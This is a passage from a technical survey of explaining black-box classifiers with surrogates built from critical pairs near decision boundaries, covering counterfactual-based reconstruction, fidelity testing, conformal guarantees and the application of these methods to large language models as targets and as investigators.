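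S² explores until it finds two different decisions, refines until it has traced the boundary between them, and then explores again, so the split between exploring and refining isn't fixed in advance. *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (2020) uses the same alternation to recover the overall shape of a boundary. One long boundary can use up the query budget. On the 101 × 101 grid, an investigator with 200 queries would use nearly all of them following the first boundary and might never enter a second region. Reserving part of the budget for random queries would prevent this. Dasarathy and colleagues suggest other ways to decide when to stop, such as using prior knowledge of how small the regions can be, or holding back the answers to some random queries and stopping once the predictions for them are good enough.

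Software testers have long faced a similar problem, since programs often fail at the edges between one kind of behaviour and another. Dobslaw and Feldt (2024), in *Automated Boundary Identification for Machine Learning Classifiers*, adapt a method from that field to spread critical pairs along the whole boundary instead of tracing one stretch of it completely. They argue that the boundary's position may matter more far from the training data, where a model is less reliable, and that methods for finding counterfactuals stay too close to known cases. Their algorithm works as follows:

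1. Choose two classes at random, and a random training example from each.
2. Move the two inputs towards each other, keeping their decisions different, until they differ by less than 0.1% of the range of every feature.
3. Find the pair in the current collection that is closest to its two nearest neighbours, and replace it with the new pair if that makes the collection more spread out.
4. Repeat until the time runs out.

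Step 2 searches for pairs with a high "program derivative", which is the difference between the two outputs divided by the distance between the two inputs. Dobslaw and Feldt use an evolutionary search for this, but plain bisection should work in about ten queries when all the features are numerical.

The experiment tested the algorithm on seven data sets, with decision trees rather than neural networks as the targets. Step 3 produced pairs that were farther apart and more evenly spaced on every data set, but those are the properties it selects for. The comparison was also unequal, because the version with step 3 ran for 2,000 rounds while the version without it kept the first 10 or 20 pairs it found. The experiment therefore doesn't show which version finds more regions for the same number of queries.

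Like ALPA, the algorithm starts every search from training examples, so it is unlikely to go beyond the range they cover. Drawing some starting points from the full range of permitted values would fix this. RICE's probe needs no data, only the valid range of each input.

An investigator who can query the network freely could reasonably choose the smallest region size, $p$, that would still matter, make $3/p$ random queries to look for regions of that size, and then bisect between inputs with different answers in widely separated places. If queries are limited, exploration is the hardest part to do with fewer of them. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves et al., 2026) describes engineers' standard solution to the same problem with slow simulations, which is to train a fast emulator on a limited number of runs and sample the emulator densely. An investigator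 could likewise train an emulator of the network, search it for likely boundaries, and query the network itself only to confirm them. But if none of the queries used to train the emulator fell in a region, sampling the emulator more densely won't provide any information about that region.

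## Is the resulting explanation faithful to the network?

A surrogate can be wrong even when probing has reached every region of the input space. It may learn a boundary in the wrong place because of where the training examples lie, and still reach 99% fidelity. Critical pairs help to position the boundary during training, and new critical pairs can test it afterwards.

### How training examples shift a boundary

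Suppose the traffic-light network changes from "stop" to "go" at 0.60 when the light is red. An investigator queries it at 0.20, gets "stop", and then finds a counterfactual at 0.61, where the decision is "go". Both examples are correct, but a surrogate that puts its threshold midway between them, at 0.405, outputs "go" between 40.5 m and 60 m from a red light, where the network outputs "stop". Its fidelity is 80.5% on distances spread evenly from 0 to 100 m. With the pair 0.59 and 0.61, the same surrogate would have put its threshold at 0.60.

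*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) attributes this displacement, called boundary shift, to mixing examples at unequal distances from the boundary. Counterfactuals lie close to it by definition, while ordinary queries can lie anywhere. Decision-tree learners usually split halfway between neighbouring values, as in the example. A neural surrogate does something similar, because training pushes its score towards 0 at every "stop" example and towards 1 at every "go" example.

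More queries reduce the shift. With nine random "stop" examples instead of one, the highest would lie at 0.54 on average, which would move the threshold to 0.575. With many features, this takes far more queries, because few random examples lie near any given stretch of boundary. Asking for counterfactuals with more confident scores doesn't help much. Wang's team points out that training drives a network's scores towards 0 and 1, so the score climbs steeply at the boundary and even a counterfactual with a score of 0.9 lies close to it.

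The shift is worse when all the counterfactuals lie on one side of the boundary. Dissanayake and Dutta consider a bank that offers counterfactuals only to applicants it refuses. The examples closest to the boundary are then all approvals, so the surrogate's boundary moves into the refused region and the surrogate approves people whom the bank's network refuses.

### Correcting the shift

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy called DualCF, which also requests a counterfactual for the first counterfactual. In the example, the query at 0.20 leads to 0.61, and a counterfactual for 0.61 might be 0.59. The surrogate trains on 0.59 and 0.61 but not 0.20. For a linear classifier, one such pair is enough to recover the whole boundary. If both counterfactuals are equally far from the boundary, their midpoint is on it and the line between them is perpendicular to it. The proof doesn't extend to nonlinear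 networks.

In tests on two artificial and three real data sets, DualCF and DualCFX, a variant that keeps the original queries, agreed best with the target network when there were few queries, but their advantage shrank as the number of queries grew. It also helped to put both members of a pair in the same training batch, so that their opposite effects on the boundary act together.

Dissanayake and Dutta change the training loss instead, for cases in which counterfactuals are available on only one side. With an ordinary loss, a surrogate score of $s$ at an approved example costs $-\ln s$. A score of 0.5 costs 0.69 and a score of 0.9 costs 0.11, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from the example. Their method, counterfactual clamping, replaces this cost for counterfactuals only. With the usual setting of 0.5, the new cost is

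$$\text{cost}(s) = \begin{cases} -\tfrac12 \ln s - \tfrac12 \ln(1-s) - \ln 2 & \text{if } s \le 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } s > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The modified loss still penalizes a counterfactual on the refused side of the surrogate's boundary, but once the counterfactual reaches the boundary, the loss no longer pushes the boundary further away. Dissanayake and Dutta compared this loss with the ordinary loss, using 400 queries and averaging over 100 runs. The target and the surrogate were both neural networks with two hidden layers.

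| Data | Real inputs, ordinary loss | Real inputs, clamped | Evenly spread inputs, ordinary loss | Evenly spread inputs, clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 91% | 94% | 84% | 91% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 92% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Credit-card default (DCCC) | 89% | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Home-equity credit (HELOC) | 91% | 96% | 92% | 94% |

Clamping raised fidelity in every row, by between 1 and 10 points. It is less reliable when the counterfactuals lie well inside the approved region, as they often do when a method aims for realistic or robust ones. Clamping lowered fidelity on evenly spread home-equity inputs from 85% to 78% when the counterfactuals came from one such method, C-CHVAE. A simpler loss that targets a score of exactly 0.5 at every counterfactual did worse than clamping. Dissanayake and Dutta suggest that this loss penalises counterfactuals that are safely inside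 the approved region, and so moves the boundary too far the other way.

They also compared clamping with DualCFX. The table gives fidelity for 200 starting queries, but the methods received different numbers of counterfactuals for them.

| Training | DCCC, real | DCCC, evenly spread | HELOC, real | HELOC, evenly spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals for refusals and approvals, ordinary loss | 96% | 90% | 96% | 93% |
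| The same plus counterfactuals of counterfactuals (DualCFX) | 99% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Counterfactuals for refusals only, clamped | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| All the DualCFX examples, clamped | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99% |

Having close examples on both sides of the boundary mattered more here than the loss. On the home-equity data, clamping with one-sided counterfactuals did worse than an ordinary loss with two-sided ones. With the full set of examples, clamping added at most two points to DualCFX. An investigator who can query the network freely therefore has little need for a special loss, because critical pairs already supply examples on both sides. The evidence for readable surrogates is indirect, since all these surrogates were neural networks. If a decision tree splits between the two members of a critical pair, it can misplace that threshold by no more than the step between them, but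 it may not split there.

*Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases with few queries. It summarises each class by a prototype, a cloud of points that lies between the class's examples and the counterfactuals. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much mass must move, and how far, to turn one cloud into another, determines where between them the prototype lies. A further term keeps the counterfactuals equally far from both prototypes, and a new input gets the class of the nearer prototype.

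With 300 queries, they report a fidelity of 93% or 94% on the same four data sets, compared with 87% to 90% for clamping and 85% to 88% for the ordinary loss. But the targets were logistic regressions, which have flat boundaries, and the surrogate's design suits exactly that case. The squared distance from an input $x$ to a prototype $Q$ is

$$W_2^2(x, Q) = \lVert x - \mu_Q \rVert^2 + v_Q$$

where $\mu_Q$ is the centre of the cloud and $v_Q$ its spread. Setting the distances to the two prototypes equal cancels the squared terms in $x$ and leaves the equation of a flat plane. Apart from an optional undecided strip around it, the surrogate's boundary can't bend, so a single prototype per class could not reproduce even the amber light.

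The figures for the two rival methods also need checking. On every data set, their fidelity falls by exactly two points and their error bars grow by exactly 0.3 for every hundred fewer queries. At 500 queries, the results for the ordinary loss, including the error bars, are identical to those that Dissanayake and Dutta published for 400 queries and a different kind of target. Independent experiments would almost never match like this, so the comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

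### How the same surrogate can score 99% and 50%

Suppose 2% of inputs lie near the boundary, and a surrogate matches the network on half of these and on all other inputs. Its overall fidelity is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 99%, but its fidelity near the boundary is only 50%, no better than a coin toss. The surrogate can therefore show how the network treats typical cases, but it can't be relied on for a borderline one.

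The red light shows how much the reference set matters. If the network's threshold is 0.60, four possible surrogates score as follows:

| Surrogate | All distances, evenly spread | Within 5 m of the boundary | The pair 0.59 and 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from 0.595 | 99.5% | 95% | 100% |
| Go from 0.58 | 98% | 80% | 50% |
| Go from 0.405 | 80.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Always go | 40% | 50% | 50% |

A surrogate gets exactly 50% on a critical pair if it ignores its input or if its threshold lies outside the pair, because the network makes a different decision for each member. Fidelity on critical pairs is therefore a strict test of the threshold's position, but it can't distinguish an error of 2 m from one of 20 m, or from having no threshold at all. Pairs with wider gaps would separate these cases. On the pair 0.55 and 0.65, for example, a surrogate with a threshold of 0.58 would match the network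 on both members, while one with a threshold of 0.405 would match it on only one. The test pairs must also be new, since a surrogate trained on a pair will usually reproduce its decisions.

In practice, it makes sense to report both fidelity on realistic inputs and the size of the position errors. Only someone who knows the road and the car can judge whether a 2 m error is harmless, and a single percentage doesn't show how large the errors are.

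### What does agreement on random inputs establish?

Paçacı and colleagues call the indirect link between the network and the program a weakness of RICE. They propose a random comparison of network and program, in which the difference would converge to zero if the two were identical, but they report no results from it.

If the surrogate and the network agree on all 300 independent random inputs in a test, the same reasoning as the $3/p$ rule lets us be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 1% of inputs. They could still disagree on some inputs, and the test doesn't show which ones. If the test finds 10 disagreements in 1,000 inputs, the true disagreement rate probably lies between 0.5% and 1.8%.

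Detecting a small displacement of the threshold takes many random distances. For a 95% chance of at least one disagreement on red, the threshold of 0.405 needs 14 random distances, 0.58 needs 149 and 0.595 needs 598. Testing a critical pair at 0.59 and 0.61 takes only two queries and rules out the first two thresholds, but not the third. However, random distances could reveal a separate stopping zone at 0.90, which the pair could not.

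The investigator also has to decide how to draw the test inputs. RICE's red-light program gives an output only when the red light is on. If the three lights are equally common and one is on at a time, the program gives an output for a third of the test inputs. The investigator should report this share along with the program's fidelity on those inputs. If the investigator instead switches each light on or off at random, five of the eight combinations have no light on or more than one, so most of the test inputs would be situations that never appeared in the training data.

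After someone corrects the program to fit the inputs from a failed comparison, those inputs can no longer test whether it matches the network. The next comparison needs new inputs.

### Attaching a fidelity to each rule

A decision tree makes it easy to report fidelity by region, because each leaf is a region with a rule attached. A leaf's fidelity can be estimated as the share of its training examples for which the network made the decision that the leaf predicts. This estimate tends to be too high, because the learning algorithm picks splits that make those shares high. Johansson and colleagues found that the estimates were six percentage points too high on average across 25 data sets, and 19 points too high on a set of sonar readings with 208 examples and about 60 features.

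Their correction sets aside a third of the training data for calibration. It uses a technique called Venn-Abers prediction, which works like this for a network with two decisions:

1. Fit the tree to the network's decisions on the other two thirds.
2. Run the calibration examples through the tree, and record the tree's score for each and the network's decision.
3. For a new case, add it to the calibration examples as if the network had refused it, and fit a rising step curve that converts the tree's score into a probability of approval.
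4. Do the same as if the network had approved it.
5. Report the two probabilities as an interval. If the leaf predicts refusal, subtract both from 1.

The interval is wide when there are few relevant calibration examples, so its width also indicates how well the investigator knows the fidelity. The average error of the estimates fell from six points to less than one, and the trees' actual fidelity stayed at 88%. On all 25 data sets, the measured fidelity lay within the average interval. This tests only the averages, so it doesn't confirm the interval for every leaf.

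Two rules from the tree for the drug-metabolism network show how useful this can be. Both use LogP, which describes how a compound spreads between an oily liquid and water.

| Rule | Prediction | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LogP at most 1.2 | does not block the enzyme | 96.1% to 100% |
| LogP above 2.5, and between 47% and 56% of carbon atoms with only single bonds | undecided | 45.1% to 65.6% |

A chemist can trust the first rule as a description of the network. The tree found no simple pattern in the second rule's region, so an investigator with queries left should probably use them there. Even the first rule's interval describes only average agreement over a large region, and any disagreements may all lie along one edge.

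Conformal prediction, a related technique, gives a guarantee in advance. Johansson and co-authors extracted rules with guaranteed fidelity in two other studies, one from 2014 on classification and one from 2022 on predicting numbers. In its simplest general form, conformal prediction for a surrogate would go as follows:

1. Query the network on $n$ inputs that played no part in fitting the surrogate.
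2. Give each one a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the share of the leaf's training examples that got the same decision.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the cut-off, where $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user accepts.
4. For a new input, list every decision whose strangeness does not exceed the cut-off.

With 99 inputs and an $\alpha$ of 5%, the cut-off is the 95th score. The list then contains the network's decision with at least 95% probability, however poor the surrogate is. A poor surrogate produces longer lists, and a list with both "approve" and "refuse" is always correct but doesn't help explain the decision.

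The guarantee requires the new inputs to come from the same source as the calibration inputs. If the calibration inputs were past applicants, the guarantee doesn't cover artificial cases. It also holds only on average, so the surrogate that was wrong on half of the inputs near the boundary would satisfy a 95% guarantee while giving a single decision every time. An investigator could calibrate separately on inputs near the boundary, and the guarantee would then hold for those inputs by themselves, but this would take more queries.

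### Should inputs that never occur count?

Someone who asks why the car stopped at a red light doesn't need a rule about lights that are red and green at once. If a surrogate is limited to a few rules, every rule about impossible inputs takes the place of one about real traffic. Fitting and testing the surrogate on realistic inputs avoids this.

But an input that shouldn't occur may occur anyway. A faulty sensor could report red and green together, and the car would still have to act. A safety inspector would consider it a fault if the network accelerated in this state, even if no driver had ever seen both lights on at once.

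A surrogate can agree with the network much more often on realistic inputs than on artificial ones. In one of Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments, which used 200 queries on the Adult income data, a surrogate trained with the ordinary loss agreed with the network on 92% of real people but only 75% of evenly spread inputs. Clamping raised these figures to 93% and 87%, so almost all of its benefit was in regions with few real people. Part of the gap may arise because eight of the 14 features are categories, such as occupation, that Dissanayake and Dutta turned into numbers. Evenly spread inputs can therefore include a person halfway between two occupations, for whom neither the network's output nor the surrogate's has a clear meaning.

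A model may also answer unrealistic probes differently from real inputs, so agreement on such probes is weak evidence about its everyday behaviour.

An investigator can separate the two uses by sorting the probes before fitting anything. For the traffic light, the investigator can use the probes with exactly one light on to fit the surrogate and measure its fidelity, and list the rest separately as faults. A fault such as "accelerates when red and green are both on" needs no further explanation. Sorting is harder for loan applicants, because nobody can write down every combination of income, age and debts that a real person might have. Excluding combinations just because they are rare would also remove some of the cases where a mistake matters most.

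### Revising a surrogate after a contradiction

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the surrogate like a scientific theory. The surrogate has to agree with every recorded observation of the network, and it is revised when a new observation doesn't fit, so it continues to change while the network is in use. Most extraction methods deliver a surrogate once. If someone later finds an input on which it disagrees with the network, its measured fidelity drops slightly but the explanation stays the same. pacX also learns from counterexamples, but it stops when it delivers its formula.

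Their algorithm, CoBoT, builds the surrogate from boxes, each of which gives a range for up to three features and a class. For every observation, LIME selects the features that contributed most to the network's decision, and CoBoT looks for a box defined on exactly those features. It revises the surrogate in three situations:

- No box uses these features. CoBoT creates one that contains only the new observation.
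- Boxes exist, but the observation lies outside all of them. CoBoT stretches a box of the right class to include it, unless this would create a conflict with other observations. In that case it creates a new box.
- The observation lies in a box of the wrong class. CoBoT dissolves the box and distributes its observations among other boxes or new ones.

If two observations have the same values for the selected features but different decisions, no arrangement of boxes can fit both. When this happens, CoBoT allows one more feature per rule, rebuilds the surrogate from the whole record, and keeps the old version for inspection.

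Müller's team tested this on a network with four hidden layers that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three age groups. After 4,177 observations, the surrogate had 20 boxes and had been revised 187 times. Only the third situation is a real contradiction, so some of the 187 revisions were for cases the surrogate had not covered yet.

The twenty boxes reproduce 4,177 decisions without an error, but much of that accuracy comes from LIME's choice of features for each observation. The boxes are spread over 16 different sets of features, so at least 12 of those sets have only one box. For these, the choice of features determines the class, and the feature values only determine whether the observation lies inside the box. CoBoT also runs LIME on the class that the network has just predicted, so the selected features can reveal that class. A reader with a new abalone can't tell which boxes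 apply without first running LIME on the network. At 5,000 altered inputs per observation, LIME used nearly 21 million queries in this test.

Müller and colleagues offer no guarantee for inputs outside the record. A long run without a revision in the log can still provide some evidence, because it limits the likely share of errors in the same way as agreement on random inputs. This works only if the observations keep coming from the same source and the network doesn't change. A retrained network needs a new surrogate, although the old inputs are still useful for querying the network.

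Waiting for contradictions to appear during normal use is slow, however, and the first person to encounter one may be harmed by it. Random queries and new critical pairs could reveal them earlier. Each critical pair would also prevent the surrogate from extending a box across the decision boundary at that point, as long as LIME selects the same features for both members.

### Can people use the explanation to predict the network?

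A surrogate can match the network perfectly and still fail as an explanation if readers misunderstand it. The direct test is to show people an explanation and ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) ran such tests on text and tabular data, comparing five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, examples at the decision boundary, comparisons with typical cases (prototypes), and a combination of all of these.

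Few of the explanation methods clearly helped people predict the model's behavior. LIME improved people's predictions on tabular data, and prototypes helped people predict how the model would respond to a changed input. There was no clear evidence that boundary examples helped with either task. People's ratings of an explanation didn't predict how much it helped them. This weakens the evidence from studies that only ask which explanation people prefer, including the part of the pilot study in which participants chose the most helpful path through a boundary tree.

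*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human participants with a learning program to test whether simulations could identify promising explanations before an expensive user study. The program received a case and its explanation and had to predict the model's decision.

| Explanation | People's accuracy | Program trained on 16 cases | Program trained on 1,000 cases |
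|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% ± 6.9 | 82.3% | 88.7% |
| Anchors | 75.8% ± 8.5 | 89.2% | 93.7% |
| LIME | 81.9% ± 8.8 | 94.2% | 100% |

The explanation methods rank in the same order for people and for the program, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to screen explanations with little effort. But the program can extract information that a person would never notice. Its perfect score with LIME suggests that the explanation of a case reveals the decision on that case, so the program could score well without understanding how the model decides. The simulation left out boundary examples because they had not outperformed LIME or Anchors with people.

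The result for boundary examples doesn't settle whether critical pairs make good explanations, because Hase and Bansal showed people examples, whereas RICE turns its pairs into a rule before anyone reads them. Each pair describes one place on the boundary, and when there are many features, it may be hard to infer from two neighbouring cases how the network will treat a third. A fairer test would give one group a rule learned from critical pairs and another a rule of the same length learned from random inputs. Both groups would then predict the network's decisions on typical and borderline cases.

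Paçacı and colleagues acknowledge that CNP still needs testing as a language for explanations. Their English sentence reverses the rule, and asking even one reader to use it to make predictions for the red light would have revealed the error.

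## Does the method carry over to large language models?

The networks discussed so far took images or lists of numbers and returned decisions or scores. A large language model takes text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can be the target network, for instance when a bank has it approve or refuse loan applications. It can also do the investigator's job of choosing inputs, reading the outputs and writing the explanation.

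### What counts as a small change to a text?

A sentence has no smallest numeric step like adding 1 to an income, but an investigator can delete a word, swap it for another, or change one fact in a fixed template. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example. Hiding the word "never" changes a model's verdict from positive to negative, so the two versions are a critical pair that differ by one word.

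Bisection can't further narrow a pair of inputs that differ only in whether one word is present, because no input lies halfway between them. It still works for numbers inside a template. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of the distance between inputs. Deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so anyone would expect the output to flip. Replacing "film" with "movie" hardly affects the meaning, so a flip there is probably a fault.

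Another difficulty is that the same prompt can produce different answers. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Kang and colleagues report that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered one true-or-false question incorrectly 92.1% of the time. If the runs are independent, submitting that question twice would give two different answers about 15% of the time. An investigator who changed a word between runs could mistake this random difference for a flip.

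If the system reveals its token probabilities, one query shows how close the decision was. Otherwise the investigator has to repeat the query to see how often the answer changes. Some systems let users turn off the random choice of tokens, which makes answers more repeatable but hides how close the decisions were. If the bank leaves the random choice on, tests run with it off also describe a different system from the one the bank uses.

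### A loan threshold with noisy answers

Suppose a bank gives a language model this template: "The applicant earns X a year, owes 20,000 and is 40 years old. Approve or refuse?" An investigator changes only X and submits each version 20 times, with these invented results:

| Income | Approvals in 20 queries | Majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 | 0 | refuse |
| 38,000 | 2 | refuse |
| 40,000 | 7 | refuse |
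| 42,000 | 11 | approve |
| 44,000 | 9 | refuse |
| 46,000 | 17 | approve |
| 48,000 | 20 | approve |

The majority decision changes three times, but the data clearly support only one change, between 38,000 and 46,000. A model that approved exactly half the time would produce between 6 and 14 approvals in about 96% of such tests, so applicants at 40,000, 42,000 and 44,000 could all have an even chance of approval. For applicants with incomes between 38,000 and 46,000, the useful explanation is that the decision is partly random.

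Narrowing the gap soon becomes expensive. The closer an income is to the threshold, the more evenly the answers split, and the more queries it takes to establish which answer is more common:

| Share of runs that give the more common answer | Queries for about a 95% chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 70% | 15 |
| 60% | 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Plain bisection works poorly when the model's answers vary between queries, because it never rechecks an answer. If the model approves 10% of applications at an income of 38,000, a search that gets one of those approvals will then look for the threshold only at lower incomes. Querying the model three times at each step and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of that mistake from 10% to 2.8%.

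The 140 queries in the example cost $1.40 at an assumed price of one cent each. That is cheap, but it covers only one figure in one template, and the result applies only to that template. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) studies functions that language models infer from a few examples, and treats the model's predictions as dependent on both the wording of the prompt and how the questions are asked. An investigator should therefore repeat at least part of the sweep with a reworded template before describing 42,000 as the model's threshold.

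### Fragmented boundaries

The loan example assumes one threshold with noise around it. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, found much less regular behaviour. They studied in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each example was a pair of numbers with a label such as "Foo" or "Bar". After 128 examples, the model had to label a new pair. They repeated this for every point on a 50 × 50 grid, using 2,500 queries per boundary.

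All six models the researchers compared, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions even when a straight line separated the two classes. More examples improved accuracy on test data but didn't make the boundary smooth. The boundary also moved when they shuffled the same 32 examples or renamed the labels. Storing one model's weights at lower precision flipped decisions where the model was most uncertain.

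Some of the irregularity in GPT-4o's boundary could be noise, since the researchers used the answer it generated. That explanation doesn't work for the open models, where they took the highest-scoring label, which involves no random choice.

Fragmentation is a particular problem when collecting critical pairs. A straight vertical boundary on a 50 × 50 grid produces 50 pairs. If 50 isolated points, 2% of the grid, get the opposite decision from all their neighbours, each adds four pairs, so 200 of the 250 pairs describe isolated exceptions. A surrogate with only the straight boundary has 98% fidelity on the grid but only 60% on the members of the pairs. Fitting a program to every pair, as RICE does, would produce a long list of exceptions.

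Zhao and colleagues found ways to smooth the boundaries. Further training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks helped more when it changed the model's earlier layers than when it changed only the final layer. Adding correctly labelled examples to the prompt at the points where the model was most uncertain also worked better than adding random ones. But these methods change the model or its prompt, so they don't help someone who has to explain the model as it is.

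The experiment tested models from 2024 or earlier on an unusual task, so current models may not make loan decisions this erratically. It still shows that high accuracy on test cases is not evidence of a smooth decision boundary.

### Finding words that act together

Changing one word at a time misses the effects of combinations of words, as with the logical function AND. A text of 100 words has $2^{100}$ masked versions, far too many to test. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, searches for the few combinations that matter.

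It writes the model's score as a sum over sets of words:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}\,F(k)$$

Here $m$ records which words the investigator has masked, $k$ is a set of words, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ counts the masked words in that set. The coefficient $F(k)$ is large if the words in $k$ have a strong joint effect. Take "never" and "fails" in the film review, with invented scores where positive numbers mean a favourable review:

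| Masked words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | +3 |
| "never" | −3 |
| "fails" | −1 |
| both | +1 |

Solving the four equations gives a coefficient of 2 for the pair, 1 for "never" alone and 0 for "fails" alone. A method that scores each word separately could assign no influence to "fails", although masking it flips the verdict.

With many words, SPEX assumes that nearly all the coefficients are close to zero and that the important sets are small. It then works in three steps:

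1. Choose masks according to an error-correcting code, a scheme that engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals.
2. Query the model on every masked version.
3. Decode the pattern of scores to identify the influential sets of words and estimate their coefficients.

The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so at fixed settings a 1,000-word text needs only 1.5 times as many queries as a 100-word text. But Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, put the number at about 20,000 even for 100 words or other features, which would cost $200 per text at one cent per query.

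Their own method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many queries. In two tasks, they observed that when a large set of words matters, smaller sets within it usually matter too, and ProxySPEX exploits this pattern. It masks words at random, queries the model, and fits boosted trees (small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones) to the scores. It then extracts the combinations of words that matter from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' performance. On four data sets, this surrogate matched the models' scores on new masks roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear surrogate.

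In one of Kang and colleagues' cases, GPT-4o mini often gave the wrong answer to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. SPEX found that the combination of the two occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

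Both methods explain one text at a time. They need a numerical score and measure how it changes, not whether the decision flips. An investigator could get critical pairs from them by searching the surrogate for a small set of words whose removal should change the decision, then checking the prediction on the model itself. However, masked sentences may be unlike the model's normal inputs. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of data sets. It also questions the comparison with human judgement, because the human annotations were flat lists of words, which don't show how the words combine.

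### Do counterfactual pairs help a small model copy a large one?

Engineers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which they call distillation. A student is seldom readable, but the problem of choosing examples is the same as for a surrogate. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations*, tested whether counterfactuals help when there are few examples:

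1. Take a labelled text and have GPT-4o rewrite it with as few changes as possible so that the label should flip, for instance from "I loved the movie" to "I hated the movie".
2. Query the teacher to check that its decision really flips.
3. Train the student on both texts together, using the labels and the teacher's probabilities.

The comparison kept the total number of examples equal, so the student with counterfactuals saw only half as many original texts. The teacher had 100 million parameters and the student 44 million, which is tiny by current standards. These are averages over six text-classification tasks, calculated from the published results:

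| Training examples | Accuracy, original texts only | Accuracy, half originals and half counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.5% | 73.7% |
| 16 | 72.7% | 78.2% |
| 32 | 76.9% | 81.5% |
| 64 | 80.3% | 82.3% |
| 128 | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| 512 | 85.9% | 85.9% |

Counterfactuals raised accuracy on the true labels by about seven points with eight examples, but not with 512. These figures do not measure fidelity to the teacher. The gain shrank considerably when Hamman and colleagues trained without the teacher's probabilities, so counterfactuals would help less with a system that returns only "approve" or "refuse".

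Hamman and colleagues also prove a bound that separates the two tasks of refining and exploring. Suppose the student matches the teacher exactly on every pair, the two members of a pair are at most $\alpha$ apart, and every point on either model's boundary lies within $\varepsilon$ of a place where a pair crosses it. Then the distance $H$ between the two boundaries satisfies

$$H \leq \alpha + \varepsilon$$

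where $H$ is the greatest distance from any point on one boundary to the nearest point on the other. Bisection makes $\alpha$ smaller, but only wider exploration makes $\varepsilon$ smaller.

All six tasks have two classes. *COFFEQA* (2026) uses counterfactual pairs to train students whose teacher writes free-form answers to questions, so there is no fixed list of labels to flip between.

### Letting a language model choose the queries

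A language model can also act as the investigator. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests this with more than 2,000 black boxes whose rules the researchers knew. Some calculate with numbers, some rearrange strings of letters, and others respond to words related to a hidden concept or look up facts. The language model chooses inputs, reads the outputs, and then describes the rule in prose, code or both.

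The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Its code succeeded on 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. Its prose descriptions of the string functions scored 82%, but that test was easier. A second model used each description to pick the function's real behaviour out of three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

Schwettmann and colleagues also gave the models ready-made examples, either instead of their own queries or as a starting point. GPT-4 scored as follows:

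| Type of function | Own queries | Given examples | Given examples, then own queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden concepts | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Factual relations | 78% | 74% | 92% |

Models had trouble exploring when the task was to find a hidden concept. They tended to start with common words such as "apple" or "dog", which give no information if the concept is arachnids. The two relevant examples among the ten supplied solved that problem. Once GPT-4 had found the right area, it could refine its hypothesis sensibly. In one case "car" scored high, so it tried other vehicles and correctly concluded from the scores for buses, boats and aeroplanes that the concept was road transport.

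The models could also miss small regions where a function behaved differently. Some numerical functions returned random values on an interval 5 to 20 units long, within a permitted range of −128 to 128. By the $3/p$ rule, finding such an interval takes about 40 to 150 random queries. An ordinary program could make these queries without having to judge where to look.

GPT-4 also made an error similar to the reversed translation of RICE's program. One function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 around an input of 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and received 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. It then wrote that the drop occurs between −6 and 0, and its code returns 0.7 at 5. Its queries had located the drop to within a few units, and running the code on the recorded inputs would have exposed the mistake.

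### Are chosen queries better than given data?

Geng, Arumugam and colleagues compared the two more systematically in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025). Their black boxes were short programs that process lists, rules that generate strings of letters, and an equation for comparing baskets of goods. GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 random examples. Its performance stopped improving at about ten examples, while a statistical method designed for each type of problem kept improving.

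When GPT-4o started with ten examples and then chose its own queries, it continued to improve. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-4o the same queries and answers as ready-made data. It did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself, so part of the benefit came from testing its own hypotheses. Similarly, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did worse with GPT-4o's queries than with its own, and only about as well as with random examples, or slightly better. A list of critical pairs collected by one model may therefore be less useful to another than it looks.

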